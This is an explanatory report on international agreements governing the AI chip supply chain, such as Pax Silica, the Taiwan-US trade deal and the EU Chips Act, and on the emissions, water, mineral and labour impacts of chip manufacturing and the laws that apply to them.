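Earlier agreements required little of their members. American and EU officials agreed in December 2022 to warn each other of disruptions to chip supply. An Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement, in force since February 2024, lets members such as Japan and the United States call an emergency meeting about a shortage, but does not require any member to ship anything. Oil importers made much stronger commitments after the 1973 embargo. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and they have a system for sharing oil in a severe shortage. A similar arrangement could work for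 gallium, but it would work badly for AI chips because they lose much of their value within a few years.

### The Pax Silica Declaration

The largest current initiative is Pax Silica, which the US State Department runs under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. Officials from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Some accounts name more founders. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, both of which were members by June 2026.

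The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers nearly the whole supply chain, from energy and mineral refining to chips, data centres and AI models. Its signatories "encourage", "seek", "support" and "intend" various kinds of cooperation. They come closest to promising supply when they say they "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the technologies of the AI economy. On protecting sensitive technology, they say only that they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies. The declaration sets no deadlines, budget or penalties, and Singapore's digital ministry calls it non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

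The Pax Silica declaration does not legally prevent a member from banning exports of a scarce material to another member, or from applying its own export law on another member's territory. The Netherlands was a member when the US Congress began to consider final terms for the MATCH Act, but membership gave the Dutch government no legal grounds to object.

The declaration doesn't mention China, but it calls for "reducing excessive dependencies" and for protection against overcapacity and dumping, which are standard American and European complaints about Chinese industry.

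### Members and money

Pax Silica grew quickly in 2026. Its second summit took place in Washington on 25 June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed for the EU that day. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members at that point, including Germany, India, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Qatar. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, counts 25 members by August.

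Pax Silica's members control most of the world's chip design, chipmaking equipment, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. They do not include Taiwan, which makes nearly all AI chips, or China, which produces most gallium. Membership also can't prevent physical disruptions. The war in Iran halted helium production in Qatar, which is a member.

Governments at the June summit also signed a separate statement on AI policy, which had 35 signatories by August. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The statement expresses a "desire" for an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

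Joining may carry an informal condition. In a leaked letter, the State Department warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. That choice would be harder for Kazakhstan, which borders China and trades heavily with it, than for Britain.

The United States has offered little money so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) searched public records and could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be small for this industry, since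 the US government awarded TSMC more than 26 times as much for its Arizona site alone. But the fund could make a real difference to a gallium refinery, or to a project that private investors would support if a government took some of the risk.

### The trade platform

The main practical project from the June summit was Pax Pass, a system for moving valuable AI goods through customs faster. Helberg presented it as part of "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Pax Pass would start in Panama, and Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that the United States committed $50 million in foreign aid to it. In August the State Department invited bids for what appears to be the same project, now called the Silicon Highway.

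Bureaucracy Times describes a process along these lines:

1. A shipper submits cargo manifests, customs declarations and other records, with a cryptographic record that makes later changes detectable.
2. Software compares the documents and estimates how risky the shipment is.
3. Customs officers concentrate their inspections on risky cargo and let the rest through quickly.

Local law would still determine who can approve or reject cargo, but the software could affect a company's business if it wrongly rated the company's shipments as risky. The published plans don't settle how a company would get such an error corrected.

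The platform could help detect diversion, for example when a shipment's weight doesn't match its description. But a pilot in Panama would probably show more about customs software than about smuggling to China, because the largest alleged smuggling cases involve Southeast Asia and most AI processors are light and valuable enough to travel by air.

Companies had eight days to apply, from 12 to 20 August. The public notice listed the programme's estimated total funding as $0, although the department had described a commitment of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times had found no record of a winner by 17 November.

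Pax Silica also plans industrial hubs. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a proposed hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, or roughly 16 square kilometres if these are American football fields. A project of that size is harder to carry out than signing a declaration because it needs land, water, electricity and the consent of people who live nearby.

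### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other members: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. This declaration concentrates on protecting technology and infrastructure, whereas the first was mostly about investment and access. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, gives its purpose as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

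The signatories proposed five working groups:

- innovation policy
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). An AI-generated summary on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), reports that the declaration's "sensitive technology" includes software, know-how, components, raw materials and the means of making them, while its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. If the summary is accurate, the working groups could take up almost any step in the supply chain, so they will have to choose priorities before they can accomplish much.

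Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that European governments objected before the signing to vague definitions, wording about superintelligence, and possible limits on Europe's freedom to regulate. 金融界 expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign within days, but Chinese coverage ten days after the ceremony still referred to the United States and nine partners. Without the Netherlands, the group lacks the only country that makes EUV lithography machines. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe has failed to turn assets like ASML into bargaining power because it has no cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors.

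*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The leaked letter about choosing sides supports the complaint about exclusion. The declaration itself restricts no trade, so the accusation of a blockade fits the members' separate export controls much better.

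### Taiwan's standing in Pax Silica

Taiwan took part in the December 2025 summit but did not sign the declaration. *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* (Chen, Wu and Gorin) reports that the United States called Taiwan a "guest contributor", along with the EU, Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Helberg insisted that Taiwan had been "at the table" for discussions of manufacturing and semiconductors, according to Focus Taiwan (2025).

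On 27 January 2026, Taiwan and the United States signed a joint statement endorsing the principles of the Pax Silica declaration (Taipei Times, 2026), but this did not make Taiwan a member. The EU, previously a guest, has since become a signatory, but Taiwan is not on The National's June list or among the San Francisco signatories.

Taiwan's absence probably has more to do with diplomacy than with doubts about its importance. Most members do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China objects when governments sign international agreements alongside it. Since the declaration gives members no enforceable benefits, Taiwan loses little by staying outside. It could lose more if the working groups begin to set security standards for foundries without guaranteeing a place for Taiwan, which has most of them.

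### The trade agreement between Taiwan and the United States

Taiwan's most important commitments are in a January 2026 deal with the United States. The American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which do the work of embassies, signed it. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects the deal to "drive a massive reshoring of America's semiconductor sector".

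The United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 percent to no more than 15 percent. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would provide credit guarantees to support another $250 billion. These guarantees would protect lenders if borrowers failed to repay, so the government would not have to spend the second $250 billion upfront.

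The deal also gives companies a reason to build chip factories in the United States. During construction, a Taiwanese company can import chips equal to 2.5 times the new factory's planned capacity without paying US national security tariffs on semiconductors. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a factory that will process 20,000 wafers a month, the allowances are

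during construction: 2.5 × 20,000 = 50,000 wafers a month

after completion: 1.5 × 20,000 = 30,000 wafers a month

The finished factory also makes 20,000 wafers, so the company can still supply American customers with 50,000 in total free of these tariffs. But it now has to make at least 20,000 of those, or 40 percent, in the United States. If its American sales grow, it must expand production there in proportion or pay a tariff on the extra imports.

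The value of these allowances depends on how broadly the United States applies its chip tariff. When the two sides made the deal, the tariff covered only a narrow range of advanced chips and exempted those going into American data centres. The allowances therefore mostly protected companies against a broader tariff the administration had threatened.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law the administration had used to impose country-by-country tariffs, including the general 15 percent rate, did not authorise them. The chip terms are based on a different law, which covers imports that threaten national security, so the ruling did not affect them directly.

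The two governments also disagreed about how much production should move. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier and lead negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, called this impossible. Lutnick's target would require Taiwan's suppliers of chemicals, parts and packaging to move as well, and many of them are small companies that benefit from being close to dozens of factories.

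### Taiwan's limits on overseas production

Taiwan's government also requires its companies to get approval for large foreign investments. A 2025 amendment to the Statute for Industrial Innovation strengthened officials' power to refuse approval on grounds of national security or economic harm.

For chips, officials have used a rule of thumb based on technology generations. If *N* is the newest generation in production in Taiwan, the older policy let companies use *N* − 1 abroad. In late 2025 officials described a stricter version that allows only *N* − 2. With 2-nanometre chips as the newest generation, the results are

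| Generation | Position | Allowed abroad under *N* − 1? | Allowed abroad under *N* − 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nanometres | *N* | No | No |
| 3 nanometres | *N* − 1 | Yes | No |
| 4 and 5 nanometres | *N* − 2 | Yes | Yes |

The rule delays when a company can move a process abroad but does not limit how much it makes there. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a process from the 4-nanometre family, so even the stricter version would let TSMC make any number of Blackwell dies in Arizona. AI chips often use a process that phone makers adopted a generation earlier, so the rule protects Taiwan's lead in technology better than its share of AI chip production.

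Its effect also depends on whether officials treat TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process as a new generation or as a version of the 2-nanometre process, with which it shares much of its transistor design. If it is a new generation, 3-nanometre production can go abroad once the 1.6-nanometre process is in use in Taiwan. Otherwise, TSMC would have to wait for the 1.4-nanometre generation, which it plans for 2028.

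The fines for breaking the investment rules are very small compared with the cost of a factory. Taiwan's government has better ways to influence TSMC, because it owns about 6 percent of the company and TSMC depends on it for land, water and electricity. Taiwan could relax the rule under American pressure, since officials can reinterpret a rule of thumb more easily than they can change a statute.

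### Conditions on American subsidies

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories in the United States. Companies that take the money must agree not to substantially expand chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years.

Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rules, a recipient can increase the capacity of an existing advanced factory in those countries by no more than 5 percent. An advanced memory factory in China that processes 100,000 wafers a month could therefore add 5,000. The limit is 10 percent for older types of chip, and a company can exceed this if at least 85 percent of the output is for the local market. The rules also restrict joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organisations.

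These conditions matter because several recipients already have factories in China. TSMC won $6.6 billion for its Arizona site, Samsung up to $4.7 billion for Texas, and SK Hynix up to $458 million for a packaging plant in Indiana. If a recipient breaks the conditions, the department can demand the whole award back. Companies that claim the separate tax credit for chip factories face a similar rule.

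The US government thus influences factories in Nanjing and Xi'an through a contract, without claiming that its law applies there. Foreign governments have less reason to object, because the companies agreed to the terms and could have turned down the money. But the conditions don't bind companies that never took a subsidy, and a company that did could repay the award if it expected to earn more than that by expanding in China. SK Hynix's $458 million award is small compared with the cost of a memory factory, and the company's need for American export licences limits its plans in China more than the subsidy conditions do.

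### The EU's emergency powers

The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, is best known for allowing subsidies to new factories. It also gives the European Commission and member states a monitoring role. They map the supply chain, watch for signs of trouble such as unusual delays or price rises, and discuss them in a European Semiconductor Board. If a shortage becomes serious enough, the EU's governments can declare a crisis on the Commission's proposal, which gives the Commission three further powers:

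- It can require companies to provide information about their production capacity and current disruptions.
- It can order certain factories to make chips for critical sectors, such as healthcare or defence, ahead of other orders.
- It can buy chips on behalf of member states that ask it to.

Companies face fines of up to €300,000 for giving false information and up to 1.5 percent of their average daily turnover for each working day they ignore a priority order. Priority orders apply mainly to factories that agreed to accept them in return for special status or public money.

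The Nexperia dispute showed that these powers do not cover plants outside the EU. The EU did not declare a crisis, but even if it had, a priority order could have sped up work at the company's European wafer factories and still produced few usable parts, because the EU could not order the plant in Dongguan to package them. The powers would help even less in a shortage of AI chips, since no factory in the EU makes Nvidia's processors.

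The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Members or companies covered | Steps covered | Binding duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Nearly the whole chain | None | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 governments | Sensitive technology and infrastructure | No trade restrictions; working groups planned | None announced |
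| Taiwan–US trade deal | Taiwan and the United States | Chip factories and imports | Tariff and investment terms | Tariffs on companies that don't build |
| Taiwan's overseas investment rules | Taiwanese companies | Newest fabrication processes | Approval before investing | Refusal and fines |
| US CHIPS Act conditions | Companies that take subsidies | Chip production in China and three other countries | Ten-year limits on expansion | Repayment of the award |
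| EU Chips Act | 27 member states and companies in the EU | Chips made or needed in the EU | Information and priority orders during a crisis | Fines |

The widest agreements impose the fewest duties. The strongest duties apply to companies seeking a government benefit, such as a subsidy or a lower tariff. Pax Silica could become more useful if its members made its benefits conditional in the same way, for example by offering faster export licences only to countries that share information about shortages. Some countries would probably then leave or never join.

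### Whether Taiwan is safer with the factories at home

Many Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book. The idea is that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan, and the United States would help defend it, because both need its chips. On this view, every factory TSMC builds in Arizona weakens Taiwan's protection. Former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling TSMC as a "protection fee" after the company announced a further $100 billion of investment in the United States in March 2025.

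The part of the argument about China has weakened, largely because of American policy. Export controls already stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced AI chips from TSMC. Chinese designers still rely on TSMC for phone and television chips, but each new restriction leaves China with less to lose from a disruption at TSMC.

American dependence on Taiwanese chips gives the United States a reason to prevent a war, but it might also make an American president reluctant to risk one, or willing to press Taiwan into concessions. Lutnick argued in September 2025 that the United States could not defend Taiwan properly if it had to get chips from there during the fighting. He proposed splitting production equally between the two, which Taiwan rejected.

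Lutnick's argument is more convincing for a small share of production in America than for half. A country's armed forces and essential services need a small fraction of the chips its economy uses, and many weapons use older types. A few factories in Arizona could cover much of that need while leaving Nvidia, Apple and most of their customers dependent on Taiwan. They would make the American military more secure without removing the commercial reasons to protect the island.

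Whether international agreements would make the supply of AI chips safer depends on the steps after wafer production. Suppose Taiwan makes 90 of every 100 AI processor dies and Arizona makes 10, but Taiwan packages all of them. A blockade would then cut the supply of finished chips to zero, because the Arizona dies could not be packaged. With enough packaging capacity in Arizona, those 10 could still be finished, as long as memory still arrived from South Korea. Amkor plans to start packaging chips in Arizona in 2028. Until large-scale packaging begins there, a new wafer factory in Arizona protects customers much better against an earthquake at one of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs than against a war.

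Even then, the change would be gradual. Taiwan's economy ministry expects Taiwan to still have 85 percent of production below 5 nanometres in 2030. If it does, losing that production would be a disaster for the AI industry, and both China and the United States would know it. It therefore seems premature to fear that Taiwan is giving away the protection its chip industry provides, or to hope that the Arizona factories will soon make the supply safe.

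Nobody can measure how much the chip industry has deterred China, because other things deter it too, including the difficulty of crossing the Taiwan Strait and the risk of war with the United States. American support for Taiwan is also older than the industry. In 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the sale of defensive weapons to the island.

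## Pollution, minerals and labour in chip production

Governments sign supply agreements to keep chip factories running, but those factories use a lot of electricity and water and produce hazardous waste. Most of this happens far from the people who use the chips. If an American company trains a model in Virginia, its data centre uses electricity there, but making the chips has already caused pollution in Taiwan and South Korea.

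Most energy rules for AI cover only data centres. The EU requires large data centres to report their electricity and water use, and Germany requires them to buy a rising share of renewable electricity. Neither rule covers chip factories. Most estimates of AI's carbon emissions exclude hardware manufacturing too, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and *More than Carbon* (2025) finds that most studies also omit mining and disposal.

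### Electricity and emissions in East Asia

Katrin W., Summer J. and colleagues (2025), in *Chipping Point*, a report for the environmental group Greenpeace East Asia, estimated how much electricity factories used to make the main Nvidia and AMD chips. They did it in four steps:

1. They estimated the number of chips from packaging capacity and market shares.
2. They used die sizes and the proportion of dies that work to calculate how many wafers those chips needed. For 2024 this gave about 185,000 processor wafers and 521,000 memory wafers.
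3. They multiplied the wafers by published figures for the electricity each one takes.
4. They applied the emissions of the local grid. Fossil fuels supplied 83 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, 69 percent of Japan's and 59 percent of South Korea's.

The table gives emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect.

| | Electricity, 2023 (GWh) | Electricity, 2024 (GWh) | Emissions, 2023 (tonnes) | Emissions, 2024 (tonnes) |
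|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 83 | 376 | 41,200 | 185,700 |
| South Korea | 135 | 315 | 58,000 | 135,900 |
| Japan | 0 | 293 | 0 | 132,100 |
| Total | 218 | 984 | 99,200 | 453,600 |

The split between South Korea and Japan is doubtful. It assumes that Micron's Japanese factories made all the memory for Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips, although SK Hynix leads that market.

The totals are probably too low because they leave out Google's chips, raw materials and the gases that escape from factories. The Taiwanese figures work out at about 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each processor wafer, which also looks low. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives total electricity use of about 28,800 GWh, or roughly 1,900 kilowatt-hours for each of the 15 million wafers the company shipped, and many of those were older types that take far fewer steps to make.

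Katrin W. and colleagues forecast between 11,550 and 37,238 GWh for 2030, up to 170 times the 2023 figure. Part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of chip, because the forecast includes wafers for flash memory, which the 2023 figure excludes.

*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates that making the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes, with a range of 430,000 to 1.07 million. The estimate covers materials and other components as well as electricity. Its figure for one H100 is 225 kilograms, while Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms for a board of eight, or 164 each. The largest difference is in memory, which Morand and colleagues put at 176 kilograms and Nvidia at 68. Morand and colleagues probably overestimate emissions from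 memory, because they had to use an old figure for how much data fits on a memory chip, and probably underestimate those from the processor, because their data came from an older Intel factory in Ireland.

These amounts are small compared with the emissions from running the chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates that operating AI data centres emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024. The two manufacturing estimates equal about 2 and 3 percent of that.

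Nvidia's accounts suggest a much larger total. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* lists 9.3 million tonnes of emissions from the goods and services Nvidia bought in the year to January 2026. These fall under Scope 3, which covers everything except a company's own sites and vehicles (Scope 1) and the electricity and heat it buys (Scope 2). Nvidia estimates that manufacturing a board of eight B200 chips emits 2,274 kilograms, or about 284 per chip, so even 5 million of these chips would account for only 1.4 million tonnes.

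The rest comes partly from other purchases and partly from how Nvidia estimates emissions. Where it has no estimate for a product, it multiplies its spending on that product by average emissions per dollar. If a memory maker doubles its prices, Nvidia's estimated emissions can rise even though the factory pollutes no more.

Chipmaking also affects the energy plans of the countries that host it. According to Katrin W. and colleagues, South Korea has approved a gas power plant of about 1 gigawatt for SK Hynix and plans another 3 gigawatts for Samsung. The plants' emissions will count against South Korea's climate targets even if American data centres use all the memory chips.

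### Water, chemicals and workers' health

Water shortages are local, unlike the damage from greenhouse gases, which is the same wherever they are emitted. TSMC's Taiwanese factories used 109 million cubic metres of tap water in 2025, 43 percent more than in 2021. They take about 15 percent of the regional supply around Hsinchu and 12 percent around Tainan. *全球9成AI晶片台灣製造 國內半導體擴張衝擊環境引關注* (許, 2026) reports that Greenpeace found farmers in Hsinchu with water problems and people in central Taiwan who complained of noise from a science park.

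TSMC had aimed to use 2.7 percent less water per layer of circuitry than in 2010, but used 8.8 percent more. It blames new factories that use water before they reach full production, and calculates that the older ones used 13 percent less. That is a fair explanation of the efficiency figure, but the new factories still add to the demand on reservoirs.

Chip factories etch wafers and clean machines with fluorinated gases. One of these, nitrogen trifluoride, warms the climate about 17,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. TSMC says it removes 96 percent of its fluorinated gases before they escape, but the rest still makes up about a tenth of its Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The company is also working with universities on ways to treat PFAS, very long-lasting chemicals that the industry uses in photoresist and elsewhere.

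Moving chip production from Taiwan to Arizona can reduce emissions from electricity but worsen water problems. According to TSMC, electricity in Arizona produces 320 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, about a third less than the 474 grams in Taiwan. But the Arizona site is in a desert, and TSMC rates its water risk as high. The company is building a plant there to reuse nearly all the site's wastewater.

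Some of the worst harm has been to workers. In 2018 Samsung apologised to people who had developed leukaemia and other diseases after working in its chip and display factories, and agreed to pay up to 150 million won (about $130,000) per case. Campaigners had pressed the company since 2007, when a 22-year-old worker, Hwang Yu-mi, died of leukaemia. The pressure came mainly from within South Korea, with little from foreign buyers of Samsung's chips.

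### One chip on two grids

How much manufacturing matters depends on where the buyer uses the chip. Take a B200, which Nvidia estimates causes 284 kilograms of emissions before it leaves the factory. Suppose it runs for five years and draws an average of 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. It will use

1 × 8,760 hours × 5 = 43,800 kilowatt-hours

| | Grid like Shanghai's, with much coal | Grid like France's, mostly nuclear |
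|---|---|---|
| Emissions per kilowatt-hour | 574 g | 21.7 g |
| Emissions from use | 25,141 kg | 950 kg |
| Emissions from manufacture | 284 kg | 284 kg |
| Manufacture as a share of the total | 1.1% | 23% |

Manufacture and use would cause equal emissions on a grid that emitted about 6.5 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Manufacturing's share of emissions is larger for a complete data centre, because the servers, storage and cooling equipment also have to be made. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, studied a group of 1,456 H100s in a French supercomputer and attributed 46 percent of its emissions to manufacturing. Without refrigerant leaks and diesel for emergency generators, which that figure includes, it would be about 42 percent. Making the H100s themselves produced only a ninth of the emissions from making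 the equipment.

Counting only electricity can also lead operators to set their chips' power limits too low. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, limited the power of H100s in a Swiss cluster and found that the chips did the most work per unit of energy at 450 watts. Including emissions from manufacture raised the best setting to 500 watts, because a slower chip spreads those emissions over less work. On a grid with seven times the emissions, including manufacture hardly changed the best setting.

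Chip designers have some control over manufacturing emissions. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a modelling study from the Belgian chip research centre imec, found that doubling an AI processor's computing units and memory raised manufacturing emissions by 141 percent if the dies sat side by side, but by 89 percent if they were stacked. Nvidia calculates that manufacturing emissions per calculation fell by 24 percent from the H100 to the B200. But emissions per chip rose by 73 percent, so total manufacturing emissions still grow unless customers buy far fewer chips.

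### Laws that apply to an imported chip

Suppose a German company imports a server whose Nvidia chips came from Taiwan. The table shows which of the main laws would apply to the chips, and adds two American laws for comparison.

| Law | Is the imported chip covered? | Who must act | What is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conflict minerals regulation | No | Importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold as ores or metals | Origin of the metal and audits of suppliers |
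| US conflict minerals rule | Yes, if the company behind it is listed in the United States | Companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Whether the same four metals came from Congo or its neighbours |
| EU due diligence directive | Indirectly, from July 2029 | Very large companies | Efforts to find and stop serious harm at suppliers |
| EU sustainability reporting directive | Indirectly | Large companies | A published report, with limited checks by an auditor |
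| EU carbon border charge | No | Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity | Emissions from production |
| EU AI Act | No | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Energy the model used |
| Taiwan's carbon fee | Yes, for work done in Taiwan | Factories that emit over 25,000 tonnes a year | Emissions from the site and its electricity |
| EU forced labour ban | Yes, from December 2027 | Companies that sell the product | Forced labour at any stage |
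| US law on forced labour in Xinjiang | Yes, on import to the United States | Importers | Whether any input came from Xinjiang |

AI hardware uses all four "conflict minerals": tungsten and tantalum in a chip's wiring, tin in solder and gold on contacts. Armed groups in eastern Congo have financed themselves from mines that produce these minerals, and in 2024 the rebel group M23 seized a mine at Rubaya that produces about 15 percent of the world's tantalum ore. The EU's conflict minerals regulation applies to companies that import the metals, so it does not cover metal already inside products made in Taiwanese or Korean factories.

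The US conflict minerals rule covers finished chips, but it only requires companies to investigate and report where their minerals come from. In 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the rule. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo. Neither the US rule nor the EU's conflict minerals regulation covers gallium or rare earths, whose export China controls for security reasons.

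The due diligence directive is much wider, covering pollution and labour abuses as well as minerals, and suppliers anywhere in the world. But in February 2026 the EU limited it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, or foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. The EU also dropped the duty to adopt a climate plan and the common EU rules on compensating victims. National authorities will be able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

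The same amendments limited sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Foreign groups with large EU sales are due to report on their 2028 financial year. A company has to include its suppliers' emissions if they are significant, but it doesn't have to reduce them.

These higher thresholds matter less for AI chips than for most goods because the companies that design and buy them are very large. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon probably all sell enough in the EU to remain covered. The cuts matter more to smaller suppliers, whose customers can now ask them for less information.

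The EU's carbon border charge makes importers pay for emissions from production abroad, much as EU factories pay for theirs. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, but not to chips. If chips were added, the charge on the 284 kilograms of emissions from making a B200 AI chip would be about €23 at €80 a tonne, less than a tenth of a percent of the chip's price. A charge that small would not persuade anyone to buy a different chip, although it would force manufacturers to measure their emissions properly.

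The AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in the EU. They must record how much energy a model used, or estimate it from the computing power, and give the figure to regulators on request. They don't have to include the energy used to make the chips. For a model trained in France on the B200s in the example, the record would leave out nearly a quarter of the chips' emissions.

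Taiwan's carbon fee applies at the factory, so it covers a chip whether the chip goes to Germany or stays in Taiwan. The standard rate began at NT$300 (about $10) a tonne for emissions in 2025. TSMC's Taiwanese factories emitted 13 million tonnes that year, which would cost about NT$3.9 billion before deductions, or 0.1 percent of the company's revenue. Companies with approved plans to cut emissions pay only NT$50 or NT$100 a tonne. The fee doesn't cover memory from South Korea, which has its own emissions trading system.

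The American law on Xinjiang is the strictest of these. US customs officers presume that anything with an input from the region involves forced labour, and they stop it unless the importer proves otherwise. Under the EU ban, by contrast, the authorities will generally have to prove that forced labour took place. Xinjiang produces much of China's silicon metal, the starting point for wafers, so in principle US customs could stop a finished chip because of one supplier there. In practice, the electronics they have stopped under the law have mainly been solar panels.

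### What buyers ask of their suppliers

Many electronics companies, including Nvidia, also use a code of conduct from an industry group, the Responsible Business Alliance. It normally limits working weeks to 60 hours and forbids suppliers to charge workers recruitment fees, which are common for migrants in Taiwan's factories. For minerals, companies rely on audits of smelters, because the few hundred smelters for the four metals are much easier to check than thousands of small mines.

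Buyers have had some effect on where chipmakers get their electricity. Liu (2026), in *Taiwan chip supply chain faces tighter green power pressure*, describes how Apple and Google press TSMC and other suppliers to find renewable power, and how TSMC passes the demand on. TSMC's renewable share rose from 9 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, but its total consumption grew so fast that its use of non-renewable electricity also rose by 40 percent. In Taiwan the renewable share was only 11 percent.

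TSMC has since promised to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 31 percent between 2025 and 2030, which would return them to their 2020 level. The Taiwan Climate Action Network, which had criticised TSMC in May 2026 for having no such target, calls this the company's first clear path to net zero.

TSMC also requires suppliers that use a lot of electricity to have an outside party verify their emissions, and 93 percent have done so. It gave 31 suppliers NT$160 million in subsidies to cut their emissions by 165,000 tonnes, but that cut is less than half a percent of TSMC's 36 million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions.

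Nvidia has done less, although Euronews (2025) quotes its claim to use only renewable electricity in the offices and data centres it controls. The claim depends partly on certificates, which let a company claim renewable power generated elsewhere. PwC's report puts Nvidia's Scope 2 emissions at 568 tonnes when such purchases are counted and 308,891 tonnes when they are not. Even the larger figure equals only about 3 percent of the emissions from the goods and services Nvidia buys.

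Greenpeace East Asia's *NVIDIA’s FY2026 Sustainability Report Reveals Scope 3 Emissions Have Nearly Tripled* calculates that Nvidia's 20 main manufacturing suppliers in East Asia get 24 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. Greenpeace East Asia also found no evidence that Nvidia had invested in renewable energy for its supply chain.

An audit can confirm that a factory has good water management procedures while the company's total water use keeps growing. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *Certification Report* (2025) on a TSMC packaging plant in Longtan found no breaches of the Alliance's standard and recommended the top rating. TSMC's tap water use in Taiwan still rose by 15 percent that year.

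### Who pays for cleaner production

Governments in producing countries often object that rules like these let rich importers set standards that others must pay to meet. India and China have made this complaint about the EU's carbon border charge. A decision in California or Brussels may force a small Taiwanese parts maker to pay for audits and renewable power, and the company may not be able to raise its prices.

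Conflict minerals provide the best evidence for the objection. After the United States passed its law in 2010, many buyers avoided Congo because that was easier than checking individual mines. The economists Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea estimated in 2016 that infant mortality rose in villages near the affected mines, probably because families lost income.

Supporters of importers' rules reply that people near the factories already suffer from pollution and water shortages, and that buyers can easily afford to help. At a premium of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, renewable electricity for all the AI chip production that Katrin W. and colleagues counted in 2024 would have cost about $49 million extra. Nvidia's revenue in roughly the same year was $130 billion.

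The EU's carbon charge on imports deducts any carbon price the producer has paid at home. If the charge ever covered chips, Taiwan could raise its own carbon fee and keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

This reply works well for TSMC, which has the profits and bargaining power to pass costs on to Nvidia, but less well for small suppliers and for miners whose customers can buy elsewhere. Importers could reduce the harm by paying part of the cost and by helping suppliers improve before dropping them.

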